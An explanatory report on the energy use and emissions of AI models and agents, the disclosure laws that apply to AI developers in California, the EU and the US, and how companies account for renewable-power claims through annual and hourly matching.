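Outsiders can measure models they can download, but their results depend heavily on the set-up. Elsworth and colleagues cite two tests of the open model Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters that found roughly 0.3 and 1.7 Wh per prompt, a sixfold difference. Commercial services process many prompts together on the same chips, which lowers the energy used per prompt. Some tests run one prompt at a time to compare models on equal terms, and so overstate the energy every model would use per prompt in commercial service.

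Hugging Face's *The GPT-OSS models are here… and they’re energy-efficient!* (2025) reports 8.31 Wh for a 100-token answer from gpt-oss-120b, 24 times Altman's figure for ChatGPT. OpenAI designed the model to fit on one chip, but the test ran on a machine with eight, probably leaving much of the hardware nearly idle. The number is less useful than the comparison with Command-A, a model of similar size that needed 19 Wh on the same machine.

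Estimates of the energy used by short chats with commercial models now agree fairly well. Bahi adjusted estimates to cover the whole server and the building's overheads, and arrived at 0.34 Wh for a short answer. Five independent estimates were within a factor of 1.8 of one another. Alex de Vries-Gao's widely quoted 2023 estimate of 3 Wh is about nine times too high for a short chat today, but it is much more accurate for newer kinds of use.

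### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before it answers, and every extra token uses energy. OpenAI reports that the smaller gpt-oss model wrote more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem in a mathematics competition, 50 times the length of Mistral AI's standard answer.

The AI Energy Score project, which Luccioni leads with Boris Gamazaychikov, tested 40 open models on 1,000 prompts. Reasoning used 30 times as much energy on average as answering without it, Fortune (2025) reported. Some models used 150 to 700 times as much, according to Ebert and colleagues. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that a Microsoft Research study found a smaller gap, with a median of 0.31 Wh for a typical query and 3.91 Wh for a long reasoning answer.

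Bahi's figure for a reasoning answer is 4.7 Wh, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh. Nine of the ten estimates behind this figure come from one modelling study, which inferred energy use from the speed of commercial services and assumptions about their hardware. A widely quoted figure of 18 Wh for GPT-5 comes from the same study. No developer has published a measured figure for a commercial reasoning model, so any of these numbers could be wrong by a factor of several.

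### Agents

An agent calls a model repeatedly as it plans, uses tools and checks its work. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which the median request by an agent carried 68,000 tokens of instructions, code and earlier steps. A typical chat prompt has about 750 to 1,050 tokens. The servers had already processed about 63,000 of the agent's tokens in earlier requests and stored the results, so only around 5,000 needed processing. An energy estimate that treated all 68,000 tokens as newly processed would therefore be far too high.

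Bahi puts the energy use of one task delegated to a coding agent at 150 Wh, as much as 440 short chat answers. Analysts produced this figure by multiplying token counts by an assumed energy per token, and nobody has checked it against a meter at a commercial data centre. Willison describes a similar estimate by Simon Couch, a heavy user of Anthropic's coding agent, that his daily use takes as much energy as 4,400 typical queries, or about one dishwasher run.

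Agents that run small models on personal devices use much less energy, so an average that combined them with other agents would not represent either group. *AgentStop* (2026) found that coding tasks on these devices could take 50 to 60 model calls, and that a failed task wasted about 3 Wh.

Energy per call, the natural equivalent of energy per prompt, is an especially misleading figure for AI agents. *Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that failed twice at a logic problem and solved it on the third attempt. It used 487 joules (0.14 Wh) over 21 calls, an average of 23 joules per call. The final attempt alone used 159 joules. The paper proposes dividing all the energy used, including on failed attempts, by the number of correct results. Another model finished all 30 of its tasks but got none right, so its energy per success was undefined.

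By that measure, asking the model once used less energy than running an agent in 41 of 45 comparisons. The exceptions were all calculations, where the agent could use a calculator. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) likewise found that more elaborate agents for software work used more energy and rarely performed better overall. These results are a reason not to use an agent for a simple question, but they are less relevant to long jobs that a single answer could not complete.

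Measuring a commercial agent's energy use is harder because the agent may call several models on different machines. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that existing tracking tools cannot follow a task split up this way and that no standard test of agents' energy use exists.

### From one prompt to a yearly total

UNU-INWEH estimates that ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.42 Wh each:

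2.5 billion × 0.42 Wh × 365 days = 383 billion Wh, or 383 GWh a year

The number of prompts dates from about mid-2025 and is probably higher now. Keeping it fixed shows how much depends on the energy per prompt:

| Energy per prompt (Wh) | Source of the figure | Yearly electricity (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | Google's median for Gemini | 219 |
| 0.34 | Altman's average for ChatGPT | 310 |
| 0.42 | UNU-INWEH's assumption | 383 |
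| 4.7 | Bahi's figure for a reasoning answer | 4,290 |
| 18 | Outside estimate for GPT-5 | 16,400 |

If ChatGPT's prompts used 383 GWh, they would account for only 0.4% of the 93 TWh that UNU-INWEH attributes to AI in 2025. Either nearly all of AI's electricity goes to other things, such as training, video, business software and other companies' services, or the average prompt uses far more than 0.42 Wh. Published figures do not show how much each explanation contributes, but a low estimate for a text prompt is poor evidence that AI as a whole uses little electricity.

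A small share of demanding requests can account for most of the energy use. If 1% of those 2.5 billion prompts started agent tasks at 150 Wh each and the rest stayed at 0.42 Wh, the yearly total would rise to about 1,750 GWh, with agent tasks using 78% of it. The median prompt would still use 0.42 Wh. UNU-INWEH calculates that shorter answers could save ChatGPT 87 to 98 GWh a year. The agent tasks in this example would add about 14 times the larger saving.

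### The rebound effect

Total energy is the energy per request multiplied by the number of requests, so it grows whenever use rises faster than efficiency. Ebert and colleagues illustrate this with web search. In 2009, Google put an ordinary search at 0.3 Wh, and people made about 792 billion searches a year. They now make about 5 trillion. If every search now used as much energy as a Gemini prompt, energy per search would be 20% lower than in 2009, but the total would be five times as high (Ebert and colleagues write six, but the result calculated from their inputs is five).

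Efficiency causes part of that growth by making AI cheaper, which is called the rebound effect. When the extra use outweighs the whole saving, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after a 19th-century observation about coal and steam engines. In a recent financial example from Panigrahy and colleagues, Uber's price per AI token halved in a year but its use grew by 450%, so its spending would have risen to 2.75 times the earlier level.

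It is harder to show that efficiency caused the extra use. Uber's staff may have used more AI because the tools had improved, and they might have done so even at the old price. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the effect is difficult to prove without total usage figures from developers. UNU-INWEH nevertheless recommends that organisations set budgets for tokens, chip time or electricity, which would limit total use whatever caused it to grow.

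### What a common standard would have to fix

In July 2025, Brookings' *As energy demands for AI increase, so should company transparency* noted that Google, Microsoft and Meta had declined to share the energy use of their prompts. Google published its study the following month, so a lack of measurements was not the obstacle, at least at Google. A standard would mainly have to specify what companies include in their totals and what they divide those totals by.

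Google's boundary is a good starting point for energy because it includes standby machines and building overheads. As with company totals, developers should publish kilowatt-hours, location-based emissions, and separate figures for on-site and indirect water use. Mistral AI did not publish kilowatt-hours. Developers should list training and hardware manufacturing on separate lines, because the share assigned to each answer depends on how many answers the model eventually gives.

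A standard would have to define the unit of work, including the length of the input and output, the reasoning setting, and whether the request involves images or video. For agents, the unit should be a whole task, and the figures should include failed attempts. A company could define success by a test, such as whether the agent's code passes its checks, though many tasks have no such test.

Most of all, companies should publish the total energy use and number of requests for each service, along with the average. Hugging Face compares a per-query figure without a total to an easyJet advertisement, banned in Britain, that promoted low emissions per passenger-kilometre while the airline's total emissions were rising. Mistral AI's own proposal is weak on this point. It would require developers to report the impact of training and of a single answer, but make it optional to disclose the share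 of a model's footprint that comes from use.

Outsiders would also need a way to check the results. Hugging Face points out that no public tool gives live energy readings for Google's own AI chips, so outsiders can't verify Google's 0.24 Wh figure. EU law makes developers document some energy use for regulators, but those documents are not public. An accountant could check a yearly total against electricity meters and server records without publishing either.

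## Disclosure laws and the AI developers that publish no footprint

A developer's yearly total would be more useful than any figure for a single prompt, but some of the best-known developers don't publish one. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026) reported in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* that, as of August 2026, seven weeks after Guterres's speech, OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed their greenhouse gas emissions, made a net-zero pledge or issued a sustainability report. Totals from these two would be especially useful because nearly everything they do is AI, so a company-wide figure would come close to a figure for AI, unlike Google's total.

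Anthropic told the reporters that it was working with Watershed, a carbon-accounting company, to measure its footprint and comply with a new California law. OpenAI said it had a sustainability steering committee and was coordinating with its data-centre partners before the California deadline. It also cited its promise to minimise water use and protect ecosystems around the data centres it is developing. Neither company gave a figure or promised to publish more than California requires. Both were hiring for the work, with Anthropic advertising for a director of infrastructure and energy accounting and OpenAI for a head of ESG (environmental, social and governance) reporting.

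SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns the AI developer SpaceXAI. SpaceX did not respond to the reporters, and the documents for its share offering earlier in 2026 did not address emissions. It did revise them to warn investors that water scarcity could hurt its business, but Guterres asked for disclosure of how data centres affect the water supply.

Companies preparing to sell shares used to volunteer more. Lyft, the ride-hailing firm, bought carbon offsets and committed to 100% renewable energy before its 2019 listing. But funds with an environmental or ESG focus attracted about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025. Only about a quarter of shareholders in the big technology companies now vote for better climate disclosure. Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at Yale School of Management, asked what incentive a company has to discuss a large risk if neither the law nor its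 shareholders require it. If he is right, the law will mostly determine whether these three developers publish a footprint.

### What changed after August

Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising about $81 billion in the largest share offering ever. Worland (2026) reported in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* that the company's filing set out a plan to move from data centres built by other companies to dedicated ones of its own. He also reported that the company is relying on gas to power the expansion and has said little about its effect on the climate.

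In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), co-founder Daniela Amodei writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work". The report assesses Anthropic's progress towards five goals, which cover subjects such as AI safety, democracy and prosperity but not the environment.

On 3 December the environmental law group ClientEarth and the European think tank Leitmotiv submitted a complaint about OpenAI to the UN Human Rights Council. According to Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026), they want the council's independent experts to clarify OpenAI's responsibilities on climate change and what information it must share. The experts can question a company and publish their opinion, but they cannot order it to disclose anything.

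### Who must report in California

The law that Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned is the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, usually called SB 253, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2023. It applies to companies organised in the United States that do business in California and have total annual revenue above $1 billion, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *California SB 253* (2026). Sales anywhere count towards the $1 billion, although some press reports say the company must earn it in California. Companies must also disclose emissions from all their locations, so one based in California has to include its data centres in Texas.

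Privately held companies such as OpenAI must report too. The law does not cover foreign developers such as France's Mistral AI unless they have a large enough American subsidiary.

A covered company has to publish its emissions every year, calculated under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard that Google, Microsoft and Amazon already follow. In 2026 companies had to report only Scope 1 and Scope 2, the emissions from their own fuel and from the energy they buy. Scope 3, which covers suppliers and customers, was to follow in 2027.

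The California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator, was slow to settle the details. It adopted the first regulation on 26 February 2026 with a deadline of 10 August, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. On 24 June, the day after Guterres asked AI companies to disclose their environmental costs, the board announced a three-month extension, the law firm Linklaters reported. The final version took effect on 12 October, four weeks before the new deadline of 10 November, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026).

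Maura Hodge, who leads KPMG's sustainability work in the United States, told Raimonde and Maxwell that companies have no standardised way to measure the emissions from training a model or making AI hardware. Methods do differ, but this is a weak reason for delay under SB 253. A company reporting Scopes 1 and 2 doesn't have to divide its electricity among models, and the emissions from making the chips it buys belong in Scope 3.

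### How renting computers shrinks the reported total

SB 253 has a gap because a developer can usually count emissions from rented servers as Scope 3. Raimonde and Maxwell pointed out in August that OpenAI and Anthropic might use this to delay reporting most of their emissions until 2027.

Suppose a developer's models use 1 TWh of electricity a year and its offices use 0.01 TWh, all of it generated at 400 grams of CO2e per kWh. Generating that electricity emits 404,000 tonnes of CO2e, whoever operates the data centre. The table shows where those tonnes would appear. It uses location-based figures and leaves out other emissions, such as those from making the chips.

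| How the developer gets its computing | Scope 1 (tonnes) | Scope 2 (tonnes) | Scope 3 (tonnes) | Owed to California in 2026 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents it from a cloud company | 0 | 4,000 | 400,000 | 4,000 |
| Operates a data centre on grid power | 0 | 404,000 | 0 | 404,000 |
| Operates a data centre and its gas plant | 400,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 404,000 |

The developer that rents from a cloud company would correctly report 1% of the total. The other 400,000 tonnes would appear in California's records only as an unidentifiable part of that company's Scope 2 total.

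Many real arrangements are less clear-cut than these. A developer might lease a whole building and install its own chips while the landlord runs the cooling. Microsoft and Google already classify such buildings differently, so two developers with similar leases could file very different totals while both follow the rules. Each should at least disclose how it classified its rented computing and how much electricity that computing used.

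SpaceX has less choice in how it classifies emissions. It runs its own Colossus data centres around Memphis, where gas turbines supply power, and if it also controls the turbines, their emissions are Scope 1. Anthropic pays SpaceX billions of dollars for computing there and could report its share of the emissions under Scope 3. As Anthropic moves into dedicated data centres, its reported Scope 1 and 2 emissions may jump even if its electricity use hardly changes. Investors comparing two years of filings would need to know how much of the rise came from reclassification.

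### The court ruling on Scope 3

On 9 November, the day before companies had to file, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that SB 253's requirement to report Scope 3 emissions is probably unconstitutional. The Ninth Circuit's ruling makes the gap harder to close, though it lets the requirement to report Scopes 1 and 2 stand. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce had sued in 2024, arguing among other things that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak.

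The outcomes differed because the judges tested Scope 3 more strictly than Scopes 1 and 2, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The majority treated Scopes 1 and 2 as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that bear on investment. To regulate such speech, a state needs a substantial interest and a rule that fits it reasonably well. California's interest in informing investors and reducing emissions was enough. The majority considered Scope 3 too far removed from a company's own operations to count as commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule no broader than necessary. It found the link between Scope 3 emissions and investors' decisions too weak.

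This reasoning fits AI developers badly. The majority described Scope 3 as "diffuse third-party conduct", which is a good description of a million customers using washing machines. But a developer rents its computing from a few suppliers under very large contracts, and could not run its business without it. An investor in Anthropic has about as much reason to know the emissions from computing that Anthropic rents as from computing it will run itself. A narrower law that covered only the electricity used by rented servers might therefore stand a better chance. California would still have to persuade judges that a customer should answer for a data center it neither owns nor controls.

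In its preliminary ruling, the court decided only which claims are likely to succeed, so Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) went too far in reporting that the court had found the Scope 3 reports "illegal". Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, concluded in *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) that the Scope 3 duty will remain on hold for the foreseeable future. In August a one-year delay seemed possible, but the delay may now become permanent.

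The appeals court told a lower court to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can survive without Scope 3. If it can't, the duty to report Scopes 1 and 2 could be struck down too. WilmerHale expected requests for a rehearing by a larger panel of judges, and perhaps an appeal to the Supreme Court.

The judges gave some weight to evidence that disclosure works, citing studies in which mandatory reporting of Scopes 1 and 2 reduced emissions by about 7 to 8%. That reduction would be welcome but small compared with the AI industry's growth. Google's reported emissions rose by 18% in 2025, so an 8% cut would offset about half a year of growth. A law limited to Scopes 1 and 2 also lets developers lower their reported emissions by renting computing from others, without actually cutting emissions.

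### The first filings and the outside estimates

Six days after the deadline, Marketplace reported that the law covers about 2,500 companies, including the big AI developers. It said neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had previously published a carbon report, but it had no figures from the new filings. No total from OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX had surfaced by early December. In August the Air Resources Board had given Raimonde and Maxwell no details of how reporting would work. In December 2024 it had said it would not penalise companies for incomplete first reports if they made a good-faith effort, so even a filing made on time may contain little.

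Outsiders have estimated the totals that developers don't publish. Leitmotiv estimates that emissions associated with OpenAI will total 115.78 million tonnes from 2026 to 2030. *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue* (Nowak and van Veen, 2026) describes this as more than the combined annual emissions of Norway and Ireland, but it compares five years of OpenAI's emissions with one year of the countries'. OpenAI's yearly average would be about 23 million tonnes, a little over a fifth of the countries' combined total and less than the 31 million tonnes that Google reported for 2025 with location-based Scope 2.

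Nowak and van Veen are campaigners who filed the complaint against OpenAI, and they have an interest in the estimate being high. It is also given to two decimal places, a precision nobody outside the company could achieve, since OpenAI does not publish its electricity use. Even so, 23 million tonnes a year is not absurd for a company with OpenAI's building plans.

*How AI is powered* (2026), by Better Data Center Project, estimates that Anthropic's emissions could reach 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028, based on the company's commitments to use computing capacity. At 400 grams per kWh, that would take 80 TWh of electricity, nearly twice what Google used in 2025. The estimate depends on suppliers finishing the planned data centres on time and on Anthropic keeping them busy, and both are uncertain. Anthropic could easily show whether the figure is too high by publishing its electricity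 use and its own forecast. A California filing that put rented computing in Scope 3 would not help anyone check either estimate.

### European rules

The European Union already requires developers to record some of the information that California's law leaves out, but keeps it from the public. Under the AI Act of 2024, developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document the computing and energy used in training. Ebert and colleagues found that the equivalent duty for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, covers computing but not energy. They also note that the Act is unclear about how the two categories overlap.

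The Act's documentation rules don't mention inference, which by UNU-INWEH's estimate accounts for most of AI's energy use. A code of practice published in 2025, which most major AI companies have signed, adds the computing used for inference. But the code is voluntary, and a developer can leave it and show compliance with the Act in another way. The legal basis for including inference is also weak, because the drafters relied on a passage about a model's "process for development", and a company could reasonably argue that answering customers' questions comes after development.

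Only public authorities may see these documents, and they must follow confidentiality rules. A regulator may therefore know how much electricity a developer used to train a model while researchers, customers and people living near the data centre do not. Even the regulator could not calculate the carbon footprint from energy use alone, because emissions depend on the grid. A training run of 50 GWh, at the lower end of the estimates for GPT-4, would cause 2,000 to 2,500 tonnes of emissions on Sweden's grid and about 30,000 on Hong Kong's, according to UNU-INWEH's emission factors.

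The Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires each data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report its energy and water use, floor area and other measures to an EU database. The threshold is low. Equipment drawing 500 kilowatts all year would use 4.4 GWh, and Microsoft's site at Hollands Kroon used almost 300 times as much. But only aggregate numbers from the database are public, so residents can't use it to look up a particular data centre. Google does not publish the electricity figure for Winschoten but presumably has to report it to the EU, so the obstacle is confidentiality rather than a lack of measurement.

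The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 comes closest to what Guterres wants from companies, because it covers carbon, water and land use and leads to public reports. A company can leave out water or land if it judges the subject immaterial to its business and its effects on the environment. Raimonde and Maxwell report that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to disclose all their emissions under the directive by 2029. Those would include Scope 3 emissions, and therefore emissions from rented computing.

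But 2029 is a long way off for an industry growing this quickly, and the EU may postpone the date again. Under pressure from the Trump administration, it has already postponed parts of the directive and narrowed it through an amendment, agreed in December 2025, that exempts many companies and requires less of the others. Google and Microsoft began publishing their carbon totals years before the directive, so it had little to do with their decision to start, although Marketplace credits EU disclosure rules for those totals.

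### The federal retreat in the United States

In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a climate disclosure rule that would have made large listed companies report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions when those emissions matter to investors. Companies sued, the SEC suspended the rule before it took effect, and under President Trump the commission stopped defending it in court, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The SEC has since moved to scrap the rule. When SpaceX and Anthropic sold shares in 2026, no federal rule required either company to publish an emissions total.

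The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has also proposed ending its greenhouse gas reporting requirements, O'Melveny reports. These generally apply to sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year, and the EPA publishes the results. A data centre that takes all its power from the grid emits far less than that on site, apart from occasional use of backup generators. One with its own gas plant would pass the threshold by generating an average of only about 7 megawatts, assuming emissions of 400 grams per kWh. The proposal would therefore end the EPA's public figures for individual sites while more developers are planning to burn gas next to their servers.

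Members of Congress can ask for such figures. In March 2026, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) published a letter to Sam Altman requesting information about OpenAI's plans to power data centres in New Mexico, Texas and Ohio with new gas plants. The four projects named in the letter total 13 gigawatts. Such a letter does not oblige the company to reply or to make its reply public.

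A bill in Congress would go further and make data centres report their energy use to the federal government. Heatmap, a climate news site, notes that most other kinds of large energy consumer already have to report theirs, while AI and cryptocurrency companies do so voluntarily. The bill would also make it easier to build gas pipelines, so supporters of disclosure might have to accept faster growth in the emissions they want companies to report.

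States have been more active on data centres' energy use, but Ebert and colleagues found no state that requires disclosure for individual AI models. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but legislators left energy and computing out of the law.

### What the rules cover

The table compares these laws with the three footprints in Guterres's request. The AI Act and the Energy Efficiency Directive require companies to report energy use. Others could estimate carbon emissions from those figures if they knew where the electricity came from.

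| Rule | Carbon | Water | Land | Level | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 253 | Scopes 1 and 2; Scope 3 on hold | No | No | Company | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Energy only | No | No | Model | No |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Energy only | Yes | Floor area only | Site | Aggregates only |
| EU Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive | If material | If material | If material | Company | Yes |
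| SEC climate rule (never in effect) | Scopes 1 and 2, if material | No | No | Company | It would have |
| EPA greenhouse gas reporting | Direct emissions of large sites | No | No | Site | Yes, unless the EPA ends it |

Ebert and colleagues compared eleven jurisdictions and found that most environmental rules for AI apply to data centres. They consider this a serious weakness, because two data centres can report the same emissions while one runs an efficient search engine and the other runs reasoning models that use far more energy per question. They are right when it comes to somebody choosing between AI services, but people in Botetourt County need figures for sites, since a figure for Gemini would not tell them how much water Google will take from their reservoir. Disclosure for models would therefore have to be added to disclosure for sites.

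They propose that governments require developers to publish the energy each model uses in inference, its results on standard efficiency tests, and where it runs. They would also give users a right to turn off generative AI features they don't need. Publishing locations would let outsiders calculate carbon emissions and water use from the energy figures, though developers may object that it reveals which data centres matter most to them. Naming only the region or grid would be precise enough for the calculation and would reveal less.

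The EU could start by publishing the training-energy figures that the AI Act already requires developers to compile, which would add little work. The objection that rivals could learn from the figures is also weaker for training than for daily use, because the total for a finished training run does not show how many customers a developer has or what it costs to serve them.

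## How a company can claim to run on renewable power

Guterres also demanded that companies power every data centre with renewable energy by 2030. A company can claim to have done this in several ways, which differ greatly in cost and in how much they reduce emissions. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, four of the largest data-centre companies, all say they already match 100% of their yearly electricity use with renewable or "clean" energy. If yearly matching is enough, all four had already met the demand when he made it.

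### Ways to buy renewable power

A company can build a solar or wind farm at the data centre. This makes its claim to run on renewable power the easiest to check, because a cable connects the two, but few sites have enough space. Amazon's *Renewable Energy Methodology* (2025) lists rooftop solar among the company's methods, though a roof can supply only a small part of the power used by the servers below it. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) describes research, still at the simulation stage, into placing small data centres at renewable energy sites and moving AI work to wherever clean power is available.

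Large buyers rely mainly on power purchase agreements. The company agrees to buy the output of a particular plant, often for 10 to 20 years and usually before construction starts, and the developer borrows the money to build it against the promised income. The plant can be far from the data centre. Under a "virtual" agreement, the plant sells its electricity on its local market, and the company and developer settle the difference between the market price and an agreed price. If the agreed price is $50 per megawatt-hour, the company pays the developer $10 per megawatt-hour when the market price is $40, and the developer pays the company $10 when it is $60. The company receives the plant's energy certificates, while its data centre continues to draw ordinary grid power.

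The cheapest way is usually to buy certificates separately from electricity, often from a plant that has been running for years. The buyer takes no risk on power prices and makes no long commitment. Microsoft used such certificates until February 2025.

Helping to finance a new wind farm and buying certificates from an old dam can look the same in a company's accounts. Meta explained in its 2023 report that it retires one certificate for every MWh it uses. A claim of "100% renewable" therefore doesn't show which of the two a company did.

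Announcements of new contracts can also mislead, because companies state their size in gigawatts (GW) of capacity, the most a plant can produce at one moment. Google signed contracts for nearly 35 GW of clean energy between 2010 and 2025, which Brandt says could power more than 28 million American homes. According to a footnote, that figure assumes every plant runs at full output all year, which no wind or solar farm does. For the 12 GW it signed in 2025, Google instead used the plants' expected output and compared it to Greece's annual electricity consumption, about 48 TWh. That is about 46% of full output, and at the same rate the 35 GW would supply about 13 million homes.

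The projects Google signed contracts for in 2025 should eventually generate more electricity than the 43.6 TWh the company used that year. But projects can take a long time to start operating after a contract is signed. Microsoft has agreements for up to 40 GW of new renewable capacity in 26 countries, of which 19 GW is running.

### Annual and hourly matching

Most "100%" claims rest on annual matching, which compares totals for a whole year. Hourly matching counts clean power only in the hour when the plant generates it:

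- Annual matching = renewable MWh bought in the year ÷ MWh used in the year.
- Hourly matching = for each hour, the smaller of the MWh bought and the MWh used, added up over the year ÷ MWh used in the year.

Suppose a data centre draws a steady 100 megawatts (MW), or 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. Its owner has a contract with a solar farm on the same grid that delivers 240 MW for ten hours and nothing for the other 14, which also comes to 2,400 MWh. Over the whole day, the solar farm's output equals 100% of the data centre's use.

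During the ten sunny hours, though, the data centre uses only 1,000 MWh, and the other 1,400 MWh of solar power goes to other customers. During the 14 dark hours it takes 1,400 MWh from the grid. The hourly match is 1,000 ÷ 2,400, or about 42%.

If the grid emits 400 grams of CO2e per kWh, generating the night-time power emits 560 tonnes. The owner can still report market-based emissions of zero because it has a certificate for every MWh. Its location-based emissions would be 960 tonnes.

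A battery can store some of the daytime surplus for the night. The figures in the table include an assumed loss of 15% of the stored energy during charging and discharging.

| Supply | Match over the day | Match by the hour | Unmatched grid power (MWh) | Emissions from it (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 MW of solar | 100% | 42% | 1,400 | 560 |
| Same, with a battery that covers four dark hours | 100% | 58% | 1,000 | 400 |
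| Same, with a battery that stores the whole surplus | 100% | 91% | 210 | 84 |
| 265 MW of solar, with a battery that covers the whole night | 110% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The battery in the last row would have to deliver 1,400 MWh every night. Amazon has invested in ten battery projects in Australia with a combined capacity of 368 MW. If they can all run at full power for four hours, a common design, they would deliver about 1,470 MWh, just enough to supply this one data centre for a night. Batteries would also help little in a cloudy week, so a company that wants to match its electricity use in every hour of the year would add wind, which often blows at night, or a steady source such as geothermal or nuclear power.

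Under annual matching, the owner reports a 100% match and zero emissions with or without a battery, so it has no accounting reason to pay for one. Under hourly matching, storing the whole surplus in a battery would cut its reported emissions from 560 tonnes to 84.

### Whether a purchase adds a new plant

A reasonable defence of annual matching is that the surplus solar power can reduce emissions elsewhere. When 1,400 MWh goes to other customers in the daytime, gas and coal plants can burn less fuel. If this avoids 400 grams of emissions per kWh, it avoids 560 tonnes in total, which cancels out the night-time emissions.

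However, the saving depends on what the surplus replaces. On a grid with plenty of solar power, a new solar farm may mostly displace existing ones at midday. Amazon cites an estimate that Australia had 7.2 TWh of surplus wind and solar energy in 2025. If half the surplus in the example went to waste, the saving would fall to 280 tonnes, leaving net emissions of 280 tonnes that the company's report would not show.

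All of this assumes that the contract caused somebody to build the solar farm. If the farm already existed and would have kept running without the contract, the data centre has added 2,400 MWh of demand and no supply. Other plants have to generate the difference, which emits 960 tonnes at 400 grams per kWh. Annual matching would put the company's emissions at zero and hourly matching at 560 tonnes, both too low. A company could even reach a perfect hourly match by buying the output of old hydroelectric dams, leaving the dams' previous customers with whatever else is on the grid.

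Additionality means that a purchase leads to new supply. It is hard to prove because nobody can observe what would have happened without the contract. A long agreement signed before construction is fairly good evidence of additionality, while a certificate from a ten-year-old wind farm is hardly any evidence.

Even a contract for a new plant may add less renewable power than it seems to. Technology companies bought record amounts of clean energy in 2024 and 2025, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the Clean Energy Buyers Association. But fewer businesses have signed wind and solar agreements in 2026, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. John Powers, a former renewables executive at Schneider Electric, blamed high prices caused by demand from data-centre companies, as well as uncertainty about accounting rules. Where grid connections limit how much developers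 can build, a technology company's contract may partly replace one that another business would have signed.

### Renewable and carbon-free targets

Nuclear power counts towards a carbon-free target but not a renewable one. If the data centre in the example bought a steady 100 MW of nuclear power instead of solar, its hourly match would be 100% carbon-free and 0% renewable. Its owner would meet a stricter timing standard than annual matching but would not meet Guterres's call for renewable power.

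This matters because the most ambitious company targets are for carbon-free power. Google and Microsoft both aim to match their electricity use hour by hour by 2030 (Plautz, 2026, *The data center clean energy debate gets granular*). The table lists the four companies' targets and their status.

| | Annual matching | Hourly goal | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 100% renewable for nine years running, to 2025 | Carbon-free by 2030 | Kept, but "getting harder" (June 2026) |
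| Microsoft | 100% renewable in the year to June 2025 | Carbon-free by 2030 | In talks on delaying or dropping it (May 2026) |
| Amazon | 100% renewable, with the deadline moved forward from 2030 to 2025 | None in its 2025 renewable commitments | Added a 2030 target for carbon per unit of electricity |
| Meta | 100% "clean and renewable" since 2020 | None on its list of goals | Annual goal kept; 2030 net-zero date under review (November 2026) |

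Google calls its hourly goal a "moonshot" and says it was always meant to be aspirational. Brandt says the goal is getting harder to meet because AI infrastructure is expanding faster than grids are getting cleaner, and because waits for grid connections are long. Google is still investing in the tools it would need to meet the goal. According to *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026), ordinary certificates don't have to show the hour when the power was generated, so the company is expanding its use of "granular" certificates that do.

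Microsoft's hourly goal, which it calls 100/100/0, requires it to buy zero-carbon energy on the same grid and in the same hour as it uses electricity, according to BTW Media. On 6 May 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft May Abandon Its Clean Energy Powered Data Centre Targets* (Marsh and Ford, 2026) reported that the company was considering whether to delay or abandon the hourly goal. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Microsoft had made no final decision. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company was looking for ways to maintain its annual goal but did not comment on the hourly one.

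The pace of building helps to explain the talks. Microsoft is adding about 1 GW of data-centre capacity every three months, BTW Media says. Running continuously, a year's additions would use 35 TWh, almost as much as the 37 TWh the company used in its 2025 fiscal year. Without the hourly goal, Microsoft could go on claiming 100% renewable power while relying on gas plants at night. It has, however, agreed to buy power from a Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania that closed in 2019 and is due to restart. Nuclear power would count towards the hourly goal but not towards a renewable one.

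In its 2023 report, Meta promised "100% renewable energy", but it now says it will match its annual use with "clean and renewable energy". The new wording would allow Meta to count nuclear power from the projects it announced in January 2026 to extend the life of nuclear plants and develop new reactors.

According to *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026), Meta became the first of the four in November to say publicly that it might change its climate deadlines. It is reviewing its 2030 net-zero goal and its near-term targets. Its electricity use grew by 35% in 2025, and the emissions from that electricity grew by almost 38%. Although Meta reported a 100% match, its total footprint was 11.9 million tonnes after counting its clean-energy contracts and 21.7 million by the location-based method.

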